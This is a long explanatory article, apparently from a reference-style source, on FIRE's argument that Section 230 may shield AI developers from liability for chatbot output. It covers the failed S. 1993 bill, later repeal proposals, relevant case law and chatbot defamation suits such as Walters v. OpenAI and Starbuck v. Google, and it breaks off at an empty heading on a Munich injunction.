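# FIRE on Section 230 and liability for generative AI outputs

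## Section 230, the 2023 bill and FIRE

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are made-up statements presented as fact. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime might sue the developer (whoever builds and offers the model). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech organisation, argues that the developer may be able to claim immunity under a 1996 law known as Section 230, that Congress should not rule this out, and that the First Amendment limits liability for a model's output in any case.

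### How Section 230 works

Section 230 grew out of two lawsuits against early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe, which hosted discussion forums without reviewing them, to a newsstand and held that it was not liable for a libel it did not know about. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post as if Prodigy had written it, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, according to FIRE's *Your guide to Section 230, the law that safeguards free speech*, more than any staff could check. A service that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did nothing. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that risk.

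Section 230(c)(1), as printed by GovInfo, forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The definition in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) says an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of online content. So the immunity depends on who made the content. If a post on a social network defames someone, that person can sue the writer, who is the post's information content provider, but not the network. The network has no immunity for what it writes itself.

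Read broadly, the words "in part" would remove most of the immunity, because almost any service that sorts, trims or formats a post plays some part in it. Many courts therefore use the material contribution test, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Under that test, a service loses its protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a user of a social network writes that a court cleared a named accountant of fraud. The network keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if an employee cuts the post down to say that the accountant committed fraud, because the network itself has then created the libel. Backpage, a classified advertising site, did something similar when it edited advertisements for sex to hide their illegality. Inserra (2026),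 in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, recounts that courts at first shielded the site, but later ones held that its rewriting had made it an information content provider.

A chatbot's output has a more complicated origin than an edited post. The user writes the prompt, other people wrote most of the training data, and the developer built the model that generated the text. Much of the debate over Section 230 and AI is about how to divide responsibility among them.

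The immunity is broad where it applies. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for merchandise celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL, but the advertisements kept reappearing. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, still held AOL immune. Before 1996, a distributor could be liable if it knew of a libel and kept carrying it, but under *Zeran* an online service is immune even after a warning. The statute makes exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property.

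### Early dismissal

In practice, Section 230 protects online services by keeping lawsuits short. Judges commonly ask whether the defendant is an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the content came from someone else. They can often answer these questions from the complaint alone and dismiss the case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Inserra, drawing on a 2019 report by the startup group Engine, puts the cost of a motion to dismiss at roughly $15,000 to $40,000, and at most about $80,000, while discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Facing those costs, a small company may settle a claim it would have won. It may also delete lawful posts to avoid such claims, an example of a chilling effect, in which fear of lawsuits or penalties suppresses lawful speech.

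The Ninth Circuit weakened this protection in August 2026. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported that the court had declined a request from Meta and TikTok to review a trial judge's refusal to dismiss parts of the litigation. In the opinion, published as FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that Section 230 gives a defence to liability but no right to avoid a trial, so a company that loses its motion to dismiss must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal. She wrote that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit expressly and had done so in an antitrust statute. Meta had cited a clause in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but the court read it as a rule about whether state or federal law prevails.

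Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, attacked the ruling in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* (2026), the blog's running file on the law. He cited the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who argues that Congress added the "cause of action" clause specifically to prevent lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that services would respond by removing users' speech at the first baseless threat.

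The ruling is narrower than some have feared. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, and they can let a losing defendant appeal early. The ruling most exposes companies with novel claims to immunity, including AI developers, because trial judges have little precedent to follow and are more likely to get the answer wrong.

A First Amendment defence can protect a developer's own speech, whereas Section 230 covers only someone else's. But a First Amendment defence often depends on facts, such as what the defendant knew when it published, and a court may not be able to settle those without discovery. Section 230 can also defeat a claim over speech that the Constitution does not protect, such as a user's deliberate libel. Congress can repeal Section 230, but not the First Amendment, by ordinary legislation.

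### Defamation and *Sullivan*

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a falsehood. The rules vary from state to state, but in general a plaintiff must prove four things:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff;
- the defendant communicated it to at least one other person;
- the defendant was at fault;
- the statement caused harm, though courts presume harm in some cases, for instance after a false accusation of a serious crime.

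A statement of pure opinion fails on the first point, and so does a joke that no reasonable reader would take as fact.

How much fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person must usually show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. The Supreme Court set that minimum in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), when it barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault. A public official or public figure must show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases. A private plaintiff who sues over a matter of public concern must also prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or to win any damages without proving actual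 injury.

The actual malice rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several small errors about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. Alabama's courts had reasoned that the Constitution did not apply because it restrains governments and this dispute was between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed because a court that applies a state's law to make someone pay for speech is exercising state power, which the First Amendment limits.

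FIRE's constitutional argument depends on that holding. If an award of damages for speech is state action, it is still state action when the defendant is an AI company or the plaintiff calls the claim negligence or product liability. But *Sullivan* still allows plaintiffs to recover for deliberate or reckless falsehoods, so it does not provide immunity. The Court also did not consider whether text that no human composed counts as anyone's speech.

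### FIRE

Alan Charles Kors, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, and Harvey Silverglate, a civil liberties lawyer in Boston, founded FIRE in 1999 as the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education. For two decades it defended students and academics against censorship on campus. In 2022 it changed "Education" in its name to "Expression" and took on all kinds of free speech cases. In its guide, FIRE calls Section 230 "critical to preserving free speech on the internet" but acknowledges that the law does not protect services for content they create or contribute to. FIRE's opponents invoke this limit against AI developers.

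### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993, on 14 June 2023. A month earlier they had held a hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other witnesses agreed that Congress needed to act on AI.

The U.S. Senate's two-page bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, would have added a definition and an exception to Section 230. It defined generative AI as an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The exception would have removed an online service's immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative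 artificial intelligence" by the service. In such cases, the service would have kept only its protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

The bill would have created no new ground for a lawsuit. A plaintiff would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or some other existing wrong, but the defendant could no longer have invoked Section 230. The bill's effect on state-law claims mattered most, since defamation and negligence both arise under state law. In criminal law, too, the bill would mainly have affected state prosecutions, because Section 230 has never barred federal ones.

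FIRE opposed S. 1993. The word "involves" is the loosest part of the bill's drafting. The exception depended on whether the service's conduct involved generative AI, and much ordinary conduct now does. A narrower bill could have confined the exception to harm from the output itself. Under S. 1993, if a social network used a model to translate a user's libellous post, the person defamed could argue that the network had lost its immunity for the post as well as the translation.

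The bill's sponsors presented it as a lesson from social media. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023), from his office, Senator Josh Hawley said that Congress could not make "the same mistakes with generative AI as we did with Big Tech" and that victims deserved "their day in court". Blumenthal wanted AI companies to "take responsibility for business decisions as they're developing products". The senators' leading example was the deepfake, a lifelike false image of a real person, which can ruin someone over words they never spoke. They described the bill as a clarification, which implies that they thought Section 230 already excluded AI output. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that judges tend to interpret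 the immunity as broadly as they can and that Hawley had proposed his bill in anticipation of that.

On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote if no senator objects. He told the chamber that the bill "just says that these huge companies can be liable like any other company", according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, blocked the request by objecting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

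### Later bills

Hawley and Blumenthal have since backed a much broader bill. The Sunset Section 230 Act, the U.S. Senate's *To repeal section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2025), would abolish the law for both social networks and AI developers two years after enactment. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it with eight other senators on 17 December 2025. Durbin argued, in a statement from Senator Lindsey Graham's office (2025), that the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. He fears that repeal would push platforms into "more censorship to protect themselves from litigation", as Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reported. When a Medill News Service reporter asked Blumenthal about the bill's chances in committee,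 he replied that he would like to see a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, reach the floor.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and co-sponsor of the sunset bill, also proposes repealing Section 230 in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her first outline, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her office, referred only to reforming Section 230. The draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on 18 March 2026 would repeal it. Title III "sunsets Section 230", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, and *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, gives the same two-year delay. Unlike S. 1993, the draft would also give people new grounds to sue AI developers, such as defective design, as would the separate AI LEAD Act.

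The nearest successor to S. 1993 is the Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill of 1 December 2025. It would exclude AI-generated content from Section 230 immunity, according to the *Deepfake Liability Act* page of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association. S. 1993 itself still has advocates, including Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who urged the Commerce Committee to enact it in his testimony, *Learning From Section 230*, on the same day that Blackburn released her draft.

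As of December 2026, none of these proposals has become law. The sunset bill was still in committee in the middle of the year, according to Policy Soup's legislation-tracking page *Sunset Section 230 Act*. Blackburn had not formally introduced her discussion draft when Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described it in March, and as far as the public record shows, she has not introduced it since. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as S. 1993 did.

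## Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment*, a question-and-answer page for general readers, argues in only three sentences that Section 230 may protect AI developers. The page is undated, but it mentions events of June 2023 and a lawyer "recently sanctioned" for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, so it was probably written that summer or soon after.

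FIRE reasons that because a model responds to a user's prompt, its output relies "on information provided by someone other than the AI's creator", so the developer "may be able to claim immunity" for it.

FIRE was right to say "may", because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, not everything that relies on such information. A newspaper article relies on what people told the reporter, but the newspaper can still be liable for it. For a chatbot's response to a prompt to be immune, the developer would have to show that it contributed nothing material to what made the output unlawful, and FIRE does not make that argument.

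Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She started from *Roommates.com*, the source of the material contribution test. In that case the Ninth Circuit denied a housing site immunity for drop-down menus that made users disclose details such as their sex, but kept it immune for whatever they typed into a blank comments box. Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box because it writes nothing until a user types something and OpenAI does not encourage unlawful prompts. She conceded that a developer would probably lose its protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers.

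Miers also relied on cases about search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley sued Google because an excerpt in its search results put the words "indecency with a child", from an unrelated case, beside his name. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune because all the words came from someone else's website. Miers argued that ChatGPT does much the same when it turns text from the web into an answer. But in a reply to a reader beneath the article, she wrote that this argument "isn't the strongest". She put more weight on the idea that the user who writes the prompt creates the content, which is close to FIRE's argument.

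The blank comment box on Roommates.com is a poor match for a chatbot. Comments there reached other readers in the user's own words, whereas a chatbot can answer a one-line prompt with paragraphs the user did not write. Miers has since changed her mind. By January 2026 she was a law professor at the University of Akron, and she said in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that chatbots produce "speech that expresses the developers' own editorial framing". She said this makes developers at least partial creators of that speech and puts them outside Section 230. She now expects generative AI to need its own new immunity.

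The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, still maintains that Section 230 covers what chatbots write. It argues that most providers of language models "resemble interactive computer services", the statute's term for online services, rather than content providers. But a company can be both. For example, a newspaper is both when its website carries its own articles and readers' comments.

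### The case against immunity

Wyden and Cox, who wrote Section 230, reject FIRE's reading. In *The authors of Section 230* (2023), they said that the law does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part", and that programs such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Cox had earlier been asked, in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), about a case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He replied that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that".

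Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, so Cox and Wyden's argument has to depend on the statute's text. Their textual argument is too hasty because it skips the material contribution test. ChatGPT plainly creates text, but the user may still supply the libelous content.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested another way to decide what Section 230 protects in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Section 230 lists "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" among the things that certain online services do, and Gorsuch took these to be protected activities. As part of a hypothetical, he then said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, content that goes beyond those activities, "and that is not protected", according to the transcript. He immediately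 added "let's assume that's right", and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, objects that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse" for people libelled by a chatbot. If a man called Alan posts a libel on a blog that WordPress hosts, the victim can sue Alan, though Volokh admits that Alan may be hard to identify, live abroad or have no money. If a chatbot makes up the libel and its developer is immune, the victim has nobody to sue. Volokh adds that a chatbot's libel may do more damage, because readers associate its answer with the credibility of the program, whereas they judge Alan's post as Alan's. FIRE's theory can answer the first objection only where the victim can sue the user, as they could sue Alan.

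### Three versions of the arson story

In an example on FIRE's question-and-answer page, a user asks ChatGPT for a story about FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, burning down the organisation's office, then spreads the story as if it were true. FIRE writes that this user is as liable for defamation as someone who wrote the story without AI.

FIRE's statutory argument is strongest here because the user supplied the accusation of arson, which is what makes the story defamatory. ChatGPT contributed plot and prose, much as a social network might correct the spelling in a libellous post. Volokh's worry about recourse does not apply, because Lukianoff can sue the user. OpenAI's position would weaken if the model added an accusation the user had not made, such as that Lukianoff was after the insurance money.

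But OpenAI hardly needs immunity in this case. The only person ChatGPT gave the story to knew it was fiction, because he had asked for it, and the damage came when he passed it on. OpenAI would probably win under ordinary defamation law, so Section 230 would mainly help it win sooner.

Suppose that a user asks in good faith who Greg Lukianoff is, and ChatGPT answers that a court convicted him of burning down his office. The accusation did not come from the user, and it may not have come from the training data either. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that a language model generally predicts likely words instead of copying text, and may make a "best guess" about people who rarely appear in its training data. An early version of ChatGPT wrote that Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had misappropriated trade secrets. He had not,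 but he had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the model may have associated his name with the subject.

FIRE's argument is weakest here, because the statute requires information "provided by another information content provider". The developer must show that somebody else provided the accusation, and neither the user nor any website did. The developer might reply that it did not choose the sentence and could not have predicted it, and so was not "responsible" for creating it. Even if a judge agreed, the developer would still need another provider. Reason raises the possibility that the chatbot itself counts as one. That would be strange, since nobody can sue a chatbot, and it would produce the gap that Volokh describes.

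A German court has treated invented output as the company's own. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *liability* archive, describes a 2026 injunction from the Regional Court of Munich over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had connected two publishers to scams, though none of the linked pages did. The court applied German law, so its ruling does not interpret Section 230, but it had to decide whose statement an invented summary is, which is also a question under Section 230.

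The hardest version is one in which ChatGPT finds a web page that falsely accuses Lukianoff of arson and repeats the accusation. Whoever wrote the page is another information content provider, and Lukianoff can sue that person. If ChatGPT quotes the page and links to it, its answer looks much like Google's excerpt in *O'Kroley*. In Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, Mike Masnick asked where anyone could draw a line between a search engine that summarises web pages and a model that does the same. Gorsuch's remark may even help the developer, since he counted "digesting" content as protected.

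But a summary can also introduce a falsehood. If the page reported that the police had cleared Lukianoff of arson, and ChatGPT mentioned the accusation but not that he was cleared, the developer would have supplied the libel. In their analysis, Henderson and colleagues therefore separate models that only quote their sources from models that retrieve pages and write new text from them. They argue against both blanket immunity and broad liability.

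A link does not prove that the model copied anything, either. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The company alleges that an AI Overview showed potential customers a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it, and cited pages that did not contain the claim. Baughman's firm represents another plaintiff who is suing Google over chatbot output, so she is not neutral. But if the allegation is true, the case resembles one in which a user asks an honest question and the model invents the answer, despite the links. To find out whether a model copied a falsehood or invented it, a judge may need the developer's records, which usually emerge only in discovery. Much of Section 230's value to a developer lies in ending a suit before discovery.

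### Objections to S. 1993

FIRE's objections to S. 1993 are stronger than its reading of Section 230. The bill would have denied immunity for all three versions of the arson story and much else, when Congress could have limited it to falsehoods that originate with the model.

The question-and-answer page describes the bill's terms without naming it, but FIRE opposed the bill by name when it signed CCIA's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), which the think tank TechFreedom organised. The fourteen signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, sent the letter to the Senate's leaders on 11 December, two days before Hawley tried to pass the bill. The letter did not endorse FIRE's view that output may qualify for immunity. The signatories noted that even supporters of Section 230 disagree about that and that no court had yet ruled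 on it, and they asked Congress not to cut the debate short.

On its own page, FIRE objects that under the bill, OpenAI would be liable to Lukianoff for giving the user "exactly what they asked for". This overstates the effect, because the bill removed a defence, and Lukianoff would still have had to prove defamation. OpenAI would have had good arguments against the claim, but it would have had to pay lawyers to make them.

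FIRE also warned that the bill would probably reach search and recommendation systems such as Google's and YouTube's. The bill defined generative AI by what a system is "capable of" generating, so the warning is persuasive for a search engine that writes summaries. It is less persuasive for software that only ranks existing videos, unless that software uses a model that could also write text.

Many services use language models to find posts that break their rules. The coalition letter's signatories argued that under S. 1993 these services would lose their main defence when a user sued over a deleted post, even if the model had written nothing. Their remaining protection would depend on whether they had acted in good faith, a question of fact that a judge can seldom settle on a motion to dismiss. The signatories also doubted that anyone could establish the "good faith" of an AI. The bill would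 thus have given services a reason to avoid tools that help them remove harmful posts.

The letter cited a Texas bill from March 2023 as an example of the danger from state law. The bill would have allowed civil suits against online services that let Texans access material helping people obtain abortions. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but the signatories warned that under S. 1993 Texas could have enforced it against any service that offered AI tools or used them for moderation. Services would still have had a First Amendment defense, but a small one might have deleted the material rather than pay to argue the case.

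The signatories' broadest claim was that merely offering predictive text could make a social network liable for all its users' posts. A judge might well have read the bill more narrowly, since it required the conduct behind the lawsuit to involve generative AI. But a plaintiff would only have needed to allege this plausibly for the network to face discovery. A network also cannot reliably tell whether a user made a post with its own AI tool, because people copy and save what such tools produce.

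One of the letter's arguments is hard to reconcile with FIRE's theory. Section 230 protects both users and services when they pass on other people's content, and S. 1993 would have removed only the services' protection. The signatories feared that someone who manipulated ChatGPT into writing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI paid. But if the prompt makes the user a source of the content, as FIRE argues, the user has no immunity for reposting it because he helped create it.

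Ari Cohn, then TechFreedom's free speech counsel and later at FIRE, criticized the bill as too broad, saying in a press release that it drew a line "with a backhoe rather than a scalpel". He also argued that it would encourage misuse, because AI companies are more attractive targets for lawsuits than the people who abuse their tools. They are more attractive targets, but someone intent on libel has little reason to care whether the victim can also sue OpenAI, so this argument is weaker than his objection to the bill's breadth.

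### Court rulings on AI tools

No American court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot wrote. Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the question "an issue of first impression", meaning one without precedent, and no decision since then seems to have settled it. The rulings so far concern AI that moderates, advertises or recommends.

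In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal trial court in northern California held that X did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate other people's posts. The ruling does little to help a developer whose model composes text, because moderating posts is different from writing them. It supports the coalition's objection, though, because it confirms an immunity that S. 1993 would have removed.

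Judges in the same district have been less willing to protect Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, also argued that Meta's tools helped create unlawful advertisements. In both cases the court treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact and declined to dismiss under Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, concluded in the firm's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that platforms may lose protection for advertisements their AI tools produce if other courts follow *Bouck*. But they cautioned that the judge had assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the decision does not bind other courts.

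These advertising cases hurt a developer whose model invents an accusation. An advertiser at least gives Meta an advertisement to improve, whereas a user who asks an honest question gives the chatbot no accusation to work from. The cases are less threatening when the user asked for the lie, because the developer can still argue that its model added nothing unlawful.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) poses a different difficulty for FIRE. A ten-year-old girl died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. The Second and Ninth Circuits had earlier ruled that Section 230 protected recommendation algorithms. If recommending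 a stranger's video counts as a company's own speech, a paragraph written by the company's chatbot surely does too.

FIRE also argues that the attitudes a developer builds into a model may be editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects. A lawyer can plead the First Amendment and Section 230 in the alternative. Under *Anderson*, though, a developer that persuades a court that the output is its own expression greatly weakens its Section 230 defence.

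In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which delays appeals. The case did not involve chatbot output, but the delay makes any immunity that AI developers have less useful. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) stressed that services without Meta's money will bear the same burden. FIRE and its allies warned in a 2023 letter that S. 1993 would undo the protection against "death by ten thousand duck-bites", a phrase from *Roommates.com* for the cumulative cost of weak lawsuits. AI developers in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, now risk much of that cost even without the bill.

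Judges have decided chatbot libel disputes on other grounds. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in 2025 on what the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes as ordinary principles of fault and damages. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents when she let *Starbuck v. Google* go ahead in July 2026.

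## Defamation claims over chatbot output

FIRE holds that defamation is just as unlawful when someone makes it with AI as when they use a blog, a printing press or a film. The user in its arson example is therefore liable for spreading ChatGPT's story as true. FIRE's answer to whether the developer is also liable is "It depends." It accepts that a model's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the people who create, own or use it, and expects much of the rest to depend on the First Amendment.

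FIRE sounded firmer in a January 2025 statement on upcoming AI bills. It wrote that liability for unlawful acts "properly falls on the perpetrator of those acts", not on the tools they use. FIRE was arguing mainly against bills like one in Texas that would have held developers liable for the risk of discriminatory output. The rule works when a person uses a model to hurt someone, but it is hard to apply when a user asks an honest question and the model falsely accuses someone of a crime, because the user has done nothing wrong. The perpetrator is then either the developer, since it offered the answer to the public, or no one, and FIRE's statement does not specify which.

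In *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, a FIRE podcast episode recorded before an audience of First Amendment lawyers in the autumn of 2024, guests discussed who is liable when a chatbot defames someone. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, said that if he only asks for information and the answer is defamatory, "the actor is not me". Andy Phillips, who represents defamation plaintiffs, said he would rather sue whoever spread the falsehood, since a person who repeats a libel is as liable as the first publisher. Wittes objected that this person may be "a troll in his basement", while the developer has plenty of money. Phillips replied that it was a thorny question whether he could hold a developer liable. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, added that there may be several developers, because one company can supply the training data,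 another build the model and a third offer it to the public. Jain also found it hard to see how Section 230 could cover a statement the model made up, and Phillips largely agreed.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

FIRE wrote on its question-and-answer page that someone had filed a defamation suit over generative AI and that it would watch the result "with great interest". The suit was probably *Walters*, which began in June 2023.

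Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, asked ChatGPT about the foundation's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). He then gave it a link to the whole document, and it replied that it could not read documents online. He tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. According to AEI, when Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. Within an hour and a half Riehl knew that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

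The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. But on 19 May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Her first reason was that the output did not communicate a defamatory fact. Riehl himself did not believe it, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed it without checking, because ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and OpenAI's terms warned of errors.

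Cason also found no proof of fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done in OpenAI's place, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing hallucinations. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters was also a public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice, a higher standard than the negligence he had failed to show.

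The last ground was damages. Walters had testified that the output did him no harm, and Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

OpenAI does not seem to have relied on Section 230. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, OpenAI's motion to dismiss argued that Riehl did not believe the output, that there was no publication and that there was no actual malice. The headings of *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024), OpenAI's brief for summary judgment, present much the same arguments and add damages.

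*Walters* is a good precedent for developers on negligence, but the rest of the ruling depends on an unusually weak claim. Only one person read the output, and he was an insider who realized it was false the same day. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's technology law blog, points to a problem with the negligence ruling. If courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets its own standard, and a smaller developer may fall short of it.

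### Robby Starbuck's suits

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had generated a false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled that August, so the case produced no ruling on Section 230 and nothing else that other plaintiffs could use.

In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October that year, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a Google spokesman said the suit mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, which the company had "addressed in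 2023". This response is weak because the 22 statements date from 2025.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements or shown actual malice or damage. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on 24 July. Her opinion does not mention Section 230. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not have to decide whether it can.

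The ruling depended heavily on Delaware's rules, which let a complaint survive if success is merely possible. Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received the statements and that two people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relied on the AI's own output, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered it to damage people its executives disliked. Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling the AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it. Adams replied that she could not, at this stage, assume that it never told the truth. Google's argument is stronger, and Starbuck will need other evidence after discovery, because a language model can make up a user count or a confession as easily as a conviction.

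Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have invoked Section 230 in these cases, though it is the one defence designed to end a suit early. Their lawyers may think the defence would fail, or they may not want to risk the first precedent against it. In *Hoover Institution's Can AI Libel You? (2026)*, a video recorded six days after the ruling, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

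### Readers who believed it

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, claims specific financial losses. It sued Google in state court in March 2025, after customers cancelled contracts because of the false story about a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says that one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive assured him the story was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Volokh thinks its case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these losses and because the company does not appear to be a public figure. If it isn't one, it can recover for the losses without proving actual malice.

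So far the parties have fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. That ruling did not address Section 230 or the merits, and there seems to have been no decision since.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that in May 2025 its AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google had relied on the warning that AI "may include mistakes" and on the idea that an Overview is only a starting point for research,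 and mentions no Section 230 defense. Keene is a limited public figure and must prove actual malice.

### The Munich injunction

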